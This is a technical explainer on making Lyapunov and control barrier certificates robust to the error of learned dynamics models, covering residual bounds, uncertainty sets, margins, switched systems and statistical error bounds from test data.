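# Robust Lyapunov and barrier conditions for learned dynamics models

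## Lyapunov and barrier certificates and the error of a learned model

In control theory, a certificate is a function of a system's state together with an inequality which, if it holds, proves something about all of the system's future behavior. A Lyapunov certificate proves stability, meaning that the system settles at a chosen resting point. A barrier certificate proves safety, meaning that the system never enters states its designers have ruled out. Both proofs require a model of the dynamics, which consists of equations for how the state changes. Accurate models of robots, aircraft and industrial plants are often unavailable, so engineers fit one to data with a neural network or another statistical method. A certificate that holds for the learned model may not hold for the real system, because the model has some error. Robust Lyapunov and barrier conditions therefore require the inequality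 to hold for every system within a stated error of the learned model.

The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach "indirect" because it first fits a model and then certifies it. Direct methods construct the certificate from recorded data without fitting a model. According to the survey, the mismatch between a fitted model and the true system "remains difficult to quantify", which limits the indirect approach mainly to particular classes of nonlinear systems.

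### Stability and safety as inequalities

Most of the work on certificates starts from a system of the form

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here x is the state (for a robot, typically positions and velocities), ẋ is its rate of change, and u is the control input, such as a motor voltage. The drift f describes how the state changes when the input is zero, and the input effect g describes how strongly and in which direction each input pushes the state. Digital controllers act at separate moments, so the discrete-time form x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), where f returns the next state, is often more convenient for them.

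A Lyapunov function V is zero at the resting point, or equilibrium, and positive everywhere else. The certificate requires V to decrease along every trajectory:

V̇ = ∇V · (f(x) + g(x)u) < 0 at every state except the equilibrium,

where ∇V is the gradient of V. In discrete time the requirement is V(x_{t+1}) < V(x_t). Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, compare this to "going downhill". V has a single lowest point, and if the state moves downhill from everywhere else, it has nowhere else to come to rest. In a mechanical system the energy is a natural candidate for V. A pendulum with friction loses energy until it hangs still.

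The decrease usually holds only in some neighborhood of the equilibrium. Suppose it holds throughout the set of states with V(x) ≤ c. A trajectory that starts in this set cannot leave, since V would have to rise above c, so the set is forward invariant. Trajectories in it also converge to the equilibrium, so the set lies within the region of attraction, which consists of all starting states whose trajectories converge there. The region of attraction may be much larger than the set that a given V certifies.

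Safety needs less than this. A barrier function h is non-negative on the safe set and negative outside it. For a car following another, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, use the distance to the car ahead minus the follower's speed times a minimum time gap. In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo proved that, under mild conditions on h, a set of this kind is forward invariant exactly when ḣ ≥ 0 at every point of its boundary. The modern condition extends the requirement to the interior:

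ḣ ≥ −γ(h),

where γ is a strictly increasing function with γ(0) = 0. Far from the boundary h is large, and the condition lets it fall quickly. Close to the boundary the permitted rate of fall shrinks, and at h = 0 it is zero, so the trajectory cannot cross. With γ(h) = ah for a positive constant a, the inequality gives h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−at), which approaches zero and never passes it.

A Lyapunov level set inside the safe set would also prove safety. However, the Lyapunov condition makes every smaller level set invariant too, so the state can never move outward, even where doing so is harmless. A barrier function lets the system move freely inside the safe set.

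So far the controller has been part of the system. The control versions of both functions ask only that a suitable input exist at each state. V is a control Lyapunov function (CLF) if some u achieves, say, V̇ ≤ −λV for a positive constant λ, and h is a control barrier function (CBF) if some u achieves ḣ ≥ −γ(h). Because u enters the dynamics linearly, each inequality is linear in u at any given state, and a computer can choose the input by solving a small quadratic program at every control step:

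minimize ‖u − k(x)‖² subject to ∇h · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −γ(h(x)).

The program takes the input k(x) from an ordinary controller and, if it violates the inequality, replaces it with the nearest input that satisfies it. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) combined Lyapunov and barrier functions in one such controller. In the usual version, the Lyapunov inequality becomes V̇ ≤ −λV + s, with a penalty on the slack s, and the barrier inequality has no slack, so when the two conflict the controller gives up some stability to preserve safety.

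### The learned model and its residual

A learned model enters the quadratic program through f and g, which appear in its constraint. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent fits a model of the dynamics to its experience and derives its control policy from that model. The data are samples of state, input and state derivative, (x_i, u_i, ẋ_i), or of state, input and next state in discrete time. In *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022) draw states and inputs uniformly over their ranges and train a network with one hidden layer to predict the derivative, minimizing the mean squared error. They then use the learned dynamics to train a second network for V and the controller. Berkenkamp and colleagues instead keep a prior model from physics and learn only its error.

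Write f̂ and ĝ for the learned drift and input effect. The residual is whatever the model leaves out:

e(x, u) = [f(x) − f̂(x)] + [g(x) − ĝ(x)]u.

When only the complete dynamics matter, this shortens to e = f − f̂.

A certificate's inequality must hold at every state in a region, but training minimizes an average over the samples, so a small training error does not guarantee that e is small everywhere. Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2019), in *Episodic Learning with Control Lyapunov Functions for Uncertain Robotic Systems*, point out that successive samples from one run depend on each other, which breaks the usual assumption of independent training data and can cause cascading errors. A controller built on the fitted model may also steer the system into states the data never covered. Their remedy is to repeatedly run the current controller, add the new data to the old, refit the model,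 and build the next controller.

### How the residual enters the proof

One line of algebra carries the residual into the certificate. The true dynamics are the model plus e, so

V̇ (true system) = ∇V · (f̂ + ĝu) + ∇V · e = V̇ (model) + ∇V · e.

The same decomposition holds with h in place of V. A check on the learned model covers only the first term, the change under the learned dynamics, and leaves out the second, which comes from the model's error. If the second term is positive and larger than the decrease in V on the model, V rises on the real system even though the check passes.

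For example, the one-dimensional model f̂(x) = −x with V = x² gives V̇ = −2x², so the certificate holds everywhere on the model. Suppose the true system is ẋ = −x + 0.2. The residual of 0.2 adds 2x · 0.2 = 0.4x to V̇, which becomes −2x² + 0.4x and is positive between 0 and 0.2. A state that starts at 0.1 therefore moves away from zero and settles at 0.2. If the residual is 1.5x instead, V̇ becomes x², and the true system moves away from the equilibrium from every nonzero starting point.

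Only the component of the model error e along the gradient ∇V affects V̇. An error that moves the state along a level set of V leaves V̇ unchanged. Learning ∇V · e instead of e is also a smaller problem, because ∇V · e is a single number whatever the dimension of the state. In the Segway simulation of Taylor and Dorobantu's group, learning the error in V̇ directly reduced the number of unknown components from four to two.

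When a barrier filter's quadratic program corrects an input, it makes the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier condition, so the model's ḣ equals −γ(h) with no margin. Any residual that lowers ḣ then violates the condition on the true system. In *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019) changed the mass and electrical parameters of a simulated Segway by up to 15% without updating the controller's model, and the model-based filter failed to keep the tilt within its safe set.

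Violating the barrier inequality need not take the state far outside the safe set, though. Suppose γ(h) = ah and the residual never lowers ḣ by more than d. Then ḣ ≥ −ah − d, and h cannot fall below −d/a on a trajectory that starts in the safe set. Ames and colleagues count among the practical merits of the barrier condition that it drives the state back when it is outside the safe set. *A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety* (2020) tested a bound of this kind on a physical Segway. Learning reduced the worst error along the barrier's gradient, and h stayed above the corresponding limit. However, the errors came from the same trajectory as the values of h, so the test confirms the inequality after the fact and does not predict the next run.

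A filter with a wrong model can still do much better than no filter. In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026), the learned component assumed a friction coefficient of 1.0. When the real coefficient was 0.70, the planner alone was unsafe on 7 of 16 obstacle layouts at 4 meters per second, while the filtered system was unsafe on 1. With so few layouts, the difference is not statistically significant at the conventional level (p = 0.07). The result is good engineering evidence for the filter, but a certificate is supposed to rule out even that one failure.

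The residual can also reduce safety earlier, while the barrier function is being learned. *V-OCBF* (2025) separates the effects of using a learned model in learning and in enforcement on a simulated vehicle. A barrier learned without the model, then enforced through a quadratic program on learned dynamics, scored 98.28 for safety, close to the result with the true dynamics. When the barrier was also trained using the learned dynamics, the score fell to 94.64. The paper attributes the drop to training the barrier on the results of actions that the model produced outside the range of the data.

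Both Segway papers of 2019 also assume that a V or h that is valid for the model is valid for the true system, meaning that some input satisfies the required inequality there too. They argue that this holds for many robots if the model has the right actuators acting in the right places. Which input satisfies the inequality remains unknown. Without the assumption, a better estimate of e may only reveal that no such input exists.

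### Drift, input effect and measured derivatives

An error in the drift, f − f̂, is the simplest kind. It might come from wind, a payload or unmodeled friction, and at a given state it doesn't depend on the control input. If its size is known, the controller can compensate with a larger input.

An error in the input effect, g − ĝ, causes a prediction error that grows with the input. If a car's brakes deliver 80% of what the model predicts, a command for 5 m/s² of deceleration falls short by 1 m/s², and a command for 10 falls short by 2. Braking harder still helps here, but it enlarges the error, and if the uncertainty in g is large enough, it may be unclear whether a larger input helps at all. Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Data-Driven Control Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems with Actuation Uncertainty*, note that many data-driven methods avoid the problem by assuming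 that g is known. The errors in f and g are also hard to separate from data, because one sample gives only the sum (f − f̂) + (g − ĝ)u_i at that state. With m inputs, separating them takes at least m + 1 samples at the same state, with suitably different inputs.

Errors in the measured derivative affect the data, not the system's motion. Sensors rarely record ẋ, so researchers estimate it from successive states. In *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021) do this for the certificate itself. They divide the change in V or h over one sampling interval by the interval's length, then subtract the derivative the model predicts. The division amplifies noise. If each position reading may be off by 1 millimeter and readings come 100 times a second, the velocity estimate may be off by 0.2 m/s, and an acceleration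 computed from the same readings by 40 m/s², about four times gravity. Longer intervals reduce the noise but average out changes in the motion within each interval.

Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Neural Barriers*, with a 38-gram quadrotor flying in a fan-driven wind of 7.6 m/s. They trained their network without differentiation, by integrating the model forward and comparing predicted with observed states. But they used finite differences to judge the network's error in flight, and these were so noisy that the team smoothed both the measured and the predicted residual with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a signal from noisy readings. The noise is easier to describe in discrete time. *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (2026) defines the measured residual as the observed next state minus the model's prediction, and treats it as the true residual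 plus noise below a known limit in each component. Noise is still a problem, because the residual's effect over a short step is small compared with the noise.

### Where an error bound can come from

Because the model error e is unknown, a robust condition replaces ∇V · e with the worst value that an error bound ε allows. The model must then satisfy the inequality with at least that much slack, which is called the robust margin.

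The most direct way to obtain the error bound ε is to compare the model's predictions with data it was not trained on and use the largest error, or a high quantile of the errors, as ε.

A second source is a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the residual can change between a state and the nearest data point. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its values at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between them. If L = 2 and the residual is 0.1 at a data point, it is at most 0.2 at any state within 0.05 of that point.

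Gaussian process regression, the third source, gives a band around its prediction that contains the true function with a stated probability if the function is regular enough. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. A kernel function sets how strongly the values at two points are correlated. Conditioning the process on data gives a mean and a standard deviation at every state, with the standard deviation typically small near the data and larger away from them.

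## What the condition demands when it must hold for every possible model

An error bound on a learned model defines a family of candidate systems, any of which could be the real one. The robust condition must hold for all of them, so it is stricter when the worst candidate can add more to V̇ or subtract more from ḣ.

### The uncertainty set

There are two ways to write down this family, the uncertainty set. As a set of functions, it contains every f that satisfies

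‖f(x) − f̂(x)‖ ≤ ε(x) at every state x in the region,

perhaps with further requirements, such as agreement with the recorded data. As a set of values, it lists the velocities the system might have at one particular state: f̂(x) + e, for every vector e no longer than ε(x). Robey, Lindemann and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Hybrid Control Barrier Functions for Uncertain Systems*, work with values. They assume an estimate of the dynamics and a function that bounds its error, which may depend on the state, the time and the input, and they treat every vector within that bound as admissible.

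A certificate inequality involves one state at a time, so checking it requires only the set of possible residual values at each state. Replacing the candidate functions with these sets can lose information, though. Suppose an engineer knows that the residual is constant, with an unknown value between −0.2 and 0.2. The set at every state is then the whole interval from −0.2 to 0.2. These sets also allow a residual that equals 0.2 at states to the right of the equilibrium and −0.2 at states to the left, even though the engineer knows the residual is constant.

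In their 2020 paper on actuation uncertainty, Taylor and colleagues build the set of values from data, without fitting an estimator to the residual. Each sample gives the model's error F_i at the state x_i under the input u_i. At another state x, let b be the unknown error in the drift and A the unknown error in the input effect. The sample then implies

‖b + Au_i − F_i‖ ≤ ε_i(x),

where ε_i(x) grows in proportion to the distance between x and x_i. The pairs (A, b) that satisfy this inequality for every sample form a convex set, which contains the true pair as long as the assumed rate of growth is large enough. A distant sample excludes little. Several nearby samples with different inputs exclude much more.

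### The worst residual at one state

The robust margin is the largest value that ∇V · e can take over the admissible residuals, so the condition on the model is

∇V · (f̂ + ĝu) + max ∇V · e < 0.

If the set is a ball, meaning that e can be any vector of length at most ε, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the worst residual points along ∇V and has length ε. The margin is therefore ε‖∇V‖.

Sometimes the bound applies to each error component separately, |e_i| ≤ ε_i, so the set of possible errors is a box. The components can vary independently, so in the worst case each has magnitude ε_i and the sign of ∂V/∂x_i. The margin is therefore the sum of ε_i|∂V/∂x_i| over the components.

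An ellipsoid suits a model whose errors are larger in some directions than in others, or whose error components are correlated. Let the set be all e with eᵀΣ⁻¹e ≤ β², where Σ is a positive definite matrix. Every such e equals Σ^(1/2)w for some w of length at most β. This reduces the problem to a ball, so the margin is β√(∇VᵀΣ∇V). If Σ is the covariance matrix of the residual, √(∇VᵀΣ∇V) is the standard deviation of ∇V · e.

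At a state where ∇V = (3, 4), a ball of radius 0.1 gives a margin of 0.5, and a box with both limits at 0.1 gives 0.7 because its corners reach farther. An ellipsoid with half-axes of 0.1 and 0.02 along the first and second coordinate axes gives about 0.31. In each case some admissible residual attains the margin, so no smaller margin would cover the whole set.

Robey and colleagues cover every norm with one formula, in which the margin is the error bound times the dual norm of the gradient. The dual norm of a vector is its largest dot product with any vector of length one, where the original norm measures the length. For a barrier function the margin has the opposite sign, because the worst residual lowers ḣ:

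∇h · (f̂ + ĝu) − ε‖∇h‖ ≥ −γ(h).

Often the engineer also knows which parts of the model can be wrong. In a mechanical system, the rate of change of position is exactly the velocity, so only the accelerations are uncertain. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, write the error as Gd, where the matrix G specifies the directions in which the unknown d acts. Their margin is ‖(∂V/∂x)G‖ε(x), so the part of the gradient orthogonal to G's columns does not affect it. They include this margin in the training loss for V and the controller, then verify the resulting inequality over the whole region, not just at the training points.

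If the effect of the control input u is also uncertain, the margin depends on u. Long, Dhiman and colleagues bound the error of the combined matrix [f g] by a number e_F in *Safe Control Synthesis with Uncertain Dynamics and Constraints* (2022). The residual is then at most e_F√(1 + ‖u‖²), so an input of norm 3 requires about 3.2 times the margin of a zero input. Because the constraint now contains the norm of u, the quadratic program becomes a second-order cone program, which is still convex and fast enough to solve online. They also handle errors in the barrier function itself, which matter for a robot that estimates obstacles from noisy sensors.

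In the probabilistic version of the same method, the gradient enters the variance of ḣ as a quadratic form, as it does in the ellipsoid margin. When the barrier function is also uncertain, ḣ contains a product of two Gaussian quantities and is no longer Gaussian. The method therefore uses Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a given mean and variance. Satisfying the condition with 99% probability then requires a margin of about 10 standard deviations, compared with 2.3 for a Gaussian. That probability also applies to each state separately, so the guarantee is weaker than a proof for every model.

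The data-based set of Taylor and colleagues poses a different difficulty because the inequality must hold for infinitely many pairs (A, b). Since the set is convex and the inequality is linear in A and b, duality replaces these constraints with a finite convex program that assigns weights to the samples. If the controller reuses an input u_i from the data, all the weight can go on that sample. The condition then uses the model's prediction, the measured error at x_i and a margin of ε_i(x)‖∇V‖, so it can be checked without knowing how the error divides between drift and input effect.

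Extrapolating beyond the sampled inputs requires a larger margin. Suppose two samples have the same ε_i, one with input 0 and the other with input 1. To apply an input of 3, the controller must weight the second sample by 3 and the first by −2, so the margin grows to 5ε_i‖∇V‖. An input halfway between the two samples would need a margin of at most ε_i‖∇V‖.

### Discrete time

In discrete time the residual is an error in the next state, and V changes by a finite amount in one step. The gradient at the predicted state is no longer enough, because V may curve upward between the predicted state and the actual one. A Lipschitz constant L_V of V covers the whole step:

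V(f̂ + e) ≤ V(f̂) + L_V‖e‖ ≤ V(f̂) + L_V ε.

The robust condition is therefore V(f̂(x, u)) + L_V ε < V(x), with a margin of L_V ε.

Suppose V = x², the predicted next state is 1, and the prediction error is at most ε = 0.1. In the worst case the next state is 1.1 and V is 1.21, which is 0.21 above its predicted value. The gradient at 1 would give a margin of 0.2, which is slightly too small. The Lipschitz constant of V between 0.9 and 1.1 is 2.2, which gives a sufficient margin of 0.22. If the engineer uses one Lipschitz constant for all states between −5 and 5, that constant is 10 and the margin is 1, almost five times what the worst case requires.

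Robey and colleagues use the local constant for this reason. They study hybrid systems, which move continuously most of the time and occasionally jump. Their example is a compass gait walker, a simple model of a two-legged robot whose velocities jump when a foot strikes the ground. Between jumps, the gradient margin applies. At a jump, the value of h at the predicted post-jump state must be at least the error bound times the Lipschitz constant of h over the states within the error bound of that prediction.

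### Constant and proportional error bounds

A scalar system shows what the margin does to a stability proof. Let

ẋ = f(x) + u, V = x²/2, u = −f̂(x) − kx,

so the input cancels the learned drift and adds a pull toward zero. Substituting the input gives ẋ = e(x) − kx, and with |e| ≤ ε,

V̇ = xe − kx² ≤ −|x|(k|x| − ε).

The right-hand side is negative only for |x| > ε/k. With k = 2 and ε = 0.2, this proves decrease only for |x| > 0.1. No argument using the same bound could prove decrease all the way to the origin, because a constant residual of 0.2 brings the system to rest at x = 0.1.

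A constant bound proves convergence to a neighborhood of the equilibrium. A system that starts at x = 1 is within 0.12 of zero after two units of time and eventually comes arbitrarily close to the interval from −0.1 to 0.1. Doubling k halves this interval but also doubles the controller's response to measurement noise, and a real actuator may be unable to deliver the larger input.

In several dimensions, the neighborhood where trajectories finally stay can be much larger than the region where V may fail to decrease. Wei and colleagues require V to decrease only outside a ball of radius μ around the equilibrium. A trajectory may enter the ball and leave it again, but it eventually stays within the smallest level set of V that contains the ball. For a quadratic V = xᵀPx, this level set extends to μ√(λ_max/λ_min), where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of P. If their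 ratio is 100, the guaranteed neighborhood is ten times as wide as the ball.

The gap closes if the error bound shrinks toward the equilibrium. Suppose |e(x)| ≤ c|x|. Then

V̇ ≤ −(k − c)x²,

which is negative at every nonzero state if c < k. With k = 2 and c = 0.5, the state converges to zero at least as fast as e^(−1.5t). The model may be considerably wrong far from the equilibrium, as long as it is exactly right at it.

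If the engineer knows the equilibrium, and therefore f(0), they can shift the model so that f̂(0) = f(0). If the residual also has Lipschitz constant L, it is then at most L|x|, which gives such a bound with c = L. This does not work if the equilibrium is uncertain. A quadrotor with an unknown payload needs an unknown thrust to hover, so the residual at the intended hovering point is not zero and no proportional bound can hold there.

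Schimperna, Worthmann and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Model Predictive Control*, prove convergence to the equilibrium from a proportional bound for general nonlinear systems in discrete time. In model predictive control, the controller uses the model to optimize a sequence of future inputs, applies the first one and then repeats the calculation from the new state. They assume that

‖f(x, u) − f̂(x, u)‖ ≤ c_x‖x‖ + c_u‖u‖.

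The Lyapunov function is the optimal predicted cost over the controller's horizon. Under the model, this cost decreases at every step by at least a fixed fraction of a quadratic function of the state and input. Model error can increase it by at most C_x‖x‖² + C_u‖u‖², where C_x and C_u become small as c_x and c_u do. Because the decrease and the possible increase are both quadratic, halving the state and input divides each by four, so if the decrease is larger at one scale, it is larger at every scale. With a constant error bound, the possible increase would stay above some fixed amount as the state and input approached zero, while the decrease would go to zero.

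The bound applies to models that approximate the Koopman operator, which represents nonlinear dynamics by their linear action on functions of the state. Kernel extended dynamic mode decomposition (kernel EDMD) builds the approximation from kernel functions centered at the data points, and is modified here so that the model agrees with the true system at the origin. The survey *Koopman operator theory* (2026) describes bounds of this type for sufficiently smooth dynamics and calls their decay toward the origin key for stabilizing a set point. *Kernel EDMD for data-driven nonlinear Koopman MPC with stability guarantees* (2025) started from bounds proportional to the state but proved only practical asymptotic stability, meaning convergence to a neighborhood of the set point.

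A proportional bound can be loose far from the equilibrium. In the scalar system, c = 1.5 allows an error of 1.5 at x = 1, where the constant bound allows only 0.2. Schimperna and colleagues therefore assume both kinds of bound. The constant one also keeps the predicted trajectories inside the region where the error bounds are valid. They call their theorem qualitative because its formulas for the horizon and the permitted error are generally too conservative to use in practice, and they leave state constraints to future work. The theorem explains why the state can converge all the way to the equilibrium, but it doesn't provide a usable threshold for c_x.

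### The cost of the margin near a safety boundary

For a barrier function the margin determines how close to the boundary the system can go. Keep the system ẋ = f(x) + u and the bound ε = 0.2, and let the safe set be x ≤ 1, so that h = 1 − x. With γ(h) = 2h, the ordinary condition on the model is

f̂(x) + u ≤ 2(1 − x),

and the robust condition lowers the right-hand side by 0.2, to 2(0.9 − x). Suppose the controller always pushes toward the boundary as hard as the condition permits. The state then approaches these limits:

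| Condition on the model | Residual −0.2 | Residual 0 | Residual +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the margin | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Without the margin | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

If the model is exact, enforcing the margin gives up the strip between 0.9 and 1, whose width is ε divided by the slope of γ, or 0.2/2 = 0.1. Without the margin, the worst residual can carry the state 0.1 beyond the boundary. A steeper γ reduces both distances. With γ(h) = 20h they fall to 0.01, but the system is allowed to approach the boundary ten times as fast from the same distance and must brake much harder near it.

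The bottom row of the table illustrates input-to-state safety, the barrier counterpart of input-to-state stability. A system is input-to-state stable if its state ends up within a distance of the equilibrium that depends on the size of the disturbance and vanishes when the disturbance does. The scalar controller above has this property. Its formula does not contain ε, and the state's final distance from the equilibrium is at most the largest residual divided by k, however large that residual is. For input-to-state safety, *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) requires a set somewhat larger than the safe set to be forward invariant. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) adds that this set must grow with the disturbance and equal the safe set when there is no disturbance.

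A robust condition fixes a bound ε in advance and ensures that the original safe set is invariant for every residual up to that size. Input-to-state safety instead bounds how far the state can leave that set for each disturbance size, which gives an enlarged invariant set. Robey and colleagues point out that input-to-state safety measures the violation but does not guarantee safety. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses the enlarged set because disturbances at the robot's inputs may prevent strict invariance of the original one.

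With a known constant ε, the difference largely disappears in the scalar example. The robust condition for h = 1 − x is the ordinary condition for the smaller barrier function h − 0.1, whose enlarged set is the original safe set. By the same inequality, if the residual reaches 0.3 when the controller assumed 0.2, the certificate fails, but the violation is limited because the state can overshoot the safe set's boundary by only 0.05.

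This limit requires a residual that stays bounded outside the safe set. Kolathaya and Ames give an example where it does not, the system ẋ = −x + x²u with safe set x ≤ 2. With zero input, a state that starts in the safe set stays there. But if a disturbance of 1 enters through u, a state that starts at 2 grows without bound, because the disturbance is multiplied by x². They add the feedback u = −x², which opposes the disturbance more strongly where the disturbance has a larger effect. For a disturbance of size d, completing the square shows that the overshoot is at most d²/4, so with d = 1 the state cannot pass 2.25.

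### Covering a plant that switches between models

The robust inequality is checked separately at each state, so the proof does not require the residual to stay the same function over time. The true system may switch between models, as long as its velocity always lies in the set of values at the current state. Wei and colleagues allow this explicitly by including a disturbance that may depend on both time and state. This extra coverage is useful against wind gusts or a shifting load, provided that the error bound includes them. It is unnecessary for a plant whose dynamics are unknown but fixed.

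Two linear models show how much more. Let ẋ = A₁x or ẋ = A₂x, with

A₁ = [[−0.1, 1], [−10, −0.1]] and A₂ = [[−0.1, 10], [−1, −0.1]],

where the inner brackets are the rows of each matrix. Both have the eigenvalues −0.1 ± i√10, so each system spirals into the origin. Each also has a simple Lyapunov function. V₁ = 10x₁² + x₂² satisfies V̇₁ = −0.2V₁ under A₁, and V₂ = x₁² + 10x₂² satisfies V̇₂ = −0.2V₂ under A₂.

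The level sets of V₁ are ellipses stretched along the x₂ axis, and those of V₂ are stretched along the x₁ axis. Ignoring the slow decay, a state that starts at (1, 0) and follows A₁ for a quarter turn moves along an ellipse to (0, −√10), more than three times as far from the origin. If the system then switches to A₂, the next quarter turn follows an ellipse stretched the other way and ends at (−10, 0). Switching every quarter turn brings the state to a distance of 100 after a full turn, or about 82 with the decay included. The turn takes only about two units of time, and the state diverges if the switching continues.

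No single V can therefore be a Lyapunov function for both models. If V decreased under both A₁ and A₂ at every nonzero state, it would also decrease along the switching trajectory, which is impossible because that trajectory moves away from the origin. For example, at (1, 1), V₁ decreases under A₁ but increases steeply under A₂.

The divergence can occur even if the plant does not change over time. The pattern above is a fixed but discontinuous function of the state that uses A₁ when x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs and A₂ when they have the same sign. *Instability in the Simplest Class of Continuous Switched Linear Systems* gives a similar example, in which the sign of xy(x² − y²) determines which matrix applies. Sets of values cannot exclude such patchwork systems, even when every function in the original family is stable.

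Every constant mixture of the two matrices is also stable, but this does not rule out instability under switching. The average of A₁ and A₂ has 5.5 and −5.5 off the diagonal, and all mixtures with fixed weights decay at the same rate of 0.1. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) discusses planar systems with this property in which some periodic switching is unstable. If the learned model were the average, a residual bound of 4.5‖x‖ would include both A₁ and A₂. With V = ‖x‖²/2, the model gives V̇ = −0.1‖x‖², but the robust condition requires a margin of 4.5‖x‖². The condition therefore fails, even though each of the two candidate plants is stable by itself.

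To prove that an unknown but fixed plant is stable, it is enough for each candidate model to have its own Lyapunov function. A robust certificate requires a single V that works for every candidate. For a finite family of models, Liberzon (2023), in *Commutation relations and stability of switched systems*, explains that a common Lyapunov function proves stability under arbitrary switching, and that converse theorems show a common function exists whenever the family has this stability. For linear models, Lin and Antsaklis (2009), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, report that stability under arbitrary switching among the matrices is equivalent to stability when the matrix varies over time in any way within their convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages.

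Quadratic functions are the easiest to search for, but the common function need not be quadratic. Lin and Antsaklis give the example of a damped spring whose stiffness switches between 0.06 and 1.94. It has no common quadratic Lyapunov function, but a piecewise quadratic function proves that it is stable under arbitrary switching. So when a search over quadratic functions fails, the uncertainty set may be too large, or there may be a common function that isn't quadratic.

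Some systems with no common V can still be proved stable using knowledge of how the plant changes, which the plain robust condition cannot take into account. In the example with A₁ and A₂, the distance from the origin at time t after a switch is at most √10·e^(−0.1t) times its value at the switch. If at least 12 units of time pass between switches, the state ends each interval closer to the origin than it began, and it converges. *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2026) restricts where switching can happen instead. Its example system switches between two matrices and is unstable under arbitrary switching, but when switches could occur only in two small regions of the state space, the training algorithm found neural Lyapunov functions, one per mode, that together proved stability.

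For a barrier function, the effect of switching depends on whether the safe set is fixed. If a given set h ≥ 0 is invariant under each candidate model separately, then by Nagumo's theorem each model satisfies ḣ ≥ 0 at the boundary, and so does a plant that switches among them. Requiring one invariant set for all models matters when the set can be chosen. Suppose the state only has to stay within a distance of 4 from the origin. Starting from (1, 0), it never gets farther than about 3.2 under A₁ and stays within 1 under A₂, so either plant is safe inside its own ellipse. But no set inside the permitted disc can contain (1, 0) and be invariant under both models, because the switching plant leaves the disc before it completes a full turn.

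## Error bounds taken from measured residuals

The easiest error bound to obtain is the largest residual on a test set of data not used in training. If the largest test residual of a quadrotor's acceleration model is 0.4 m/s², then the bound is ε = 0.4 m/s². Residuals on the training data would be too small, because the model was fitted to reduce them.

The statement "the model's error is at most 0.4" can mean that no residual in the test set was larger than 0.4, that a new state drawn in the same way will have a larger residual only with some small probability, or that the bound holds at every state in the region. A robust certificate relies on the third meaning, which no finite test set can establish without an assumption about the residual between the test points, such as a Lipschitz constant. Independent sampling establishes the second, and the probability is easy to calculate.

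### What N independent test points establish

Draw N test points independently from some distribution over states and inputs, for example uniformly over the region. Let M be the largest residual among them, and let p be the probability that a new point from the same distribution has a residual above M. For p to exceed some value p₀, all N test points must have missed the part of the distribution, with probability at least p₀, where the residuals are largest. Each point misses it with probability at most 1 − p₀, so

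P(p > p₀) ≤ (1 − p₀)^N ≤ e^(−Np₀).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives p₀ = ln(1/δ)/N, so with confidence 1 − δ, at most a fraction p₀ of the sampling distribution has a residual above M.

For N = 10,000 and a confidence of 99.9%, ln(1/δ) is about 6.9, so the fraction of residuals that may exceed M, the largest one measured, is about 0.07%. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of states, the type of model or the smoothness of the dynamics, but it doesn't limit how large the residuals in that 0.07% can be. If measurement noise can change each residual by up to ν, the bound has to be M + ν, because noise may have made the largest residual look smaller than it was.

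In high dimensions, a part of the region can be wide in every dimension and still fill only a small fraction of the volume. For a system with six states, a cube whose sides are one fifth as long as the region's fills 0.2⁶, or 0.0064%, of the volume. The probability that 10,000 uniform test points all miss this cube is 53%. If they do, the model could be badly wrong throughout the cube without affecting M, and a controller that holds the system there would encounter the error at every step.

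### From single points to whole runs

A certificate is useful only if the bound holds for a whole run. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps and the state at each step has the same distribution as the test points. By the union bound, the probability that at least one residual exceeds M is at most 1,000 × 0.069% = 69%. If the steps are independent, the actual probability could be 50%, so the union bound is not far off. Reducing the union bound to 1% would take about 690,000 test points.

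The assumption about the distribution is also doubtful, because test points drawn uniformly over the region differ greatly from the states of a controlled system. Successive states are close together, and they concentrate where the controller drives the system.

Treating each run as one data point avoids both problems, provided that future runs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. The engineer records N independent runs and finds the largest residual across them. By the earlier argument, with confidence 1 − δ, at most a fraction ln(1/δ)/N of future runs will have a residual above this value. About 690 runs are enough to bound that fraction by 1% at 99.9% confidence. At 1,000 steps per run, this is again 690,000 measurements, but the steps within a run may depend on each other in any way.

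*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) considers bounding the errors of multi-step predictions either by applying a union bound to separate error bounds for each step or by using a single bound for the whole time series. It describes the single bound as more efficient.

### Conformal prediction

A bound equal to the largest score depends entirely on one measurement, and a single outlier can make it uselessly large. Conformal prediction uses a quantile instead. Let S₁, …, S_N be the scores, from single points or whole runs, and let α be the acceptable probability of failure. Sort the scores and set ε to the one with rank

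k = ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉,

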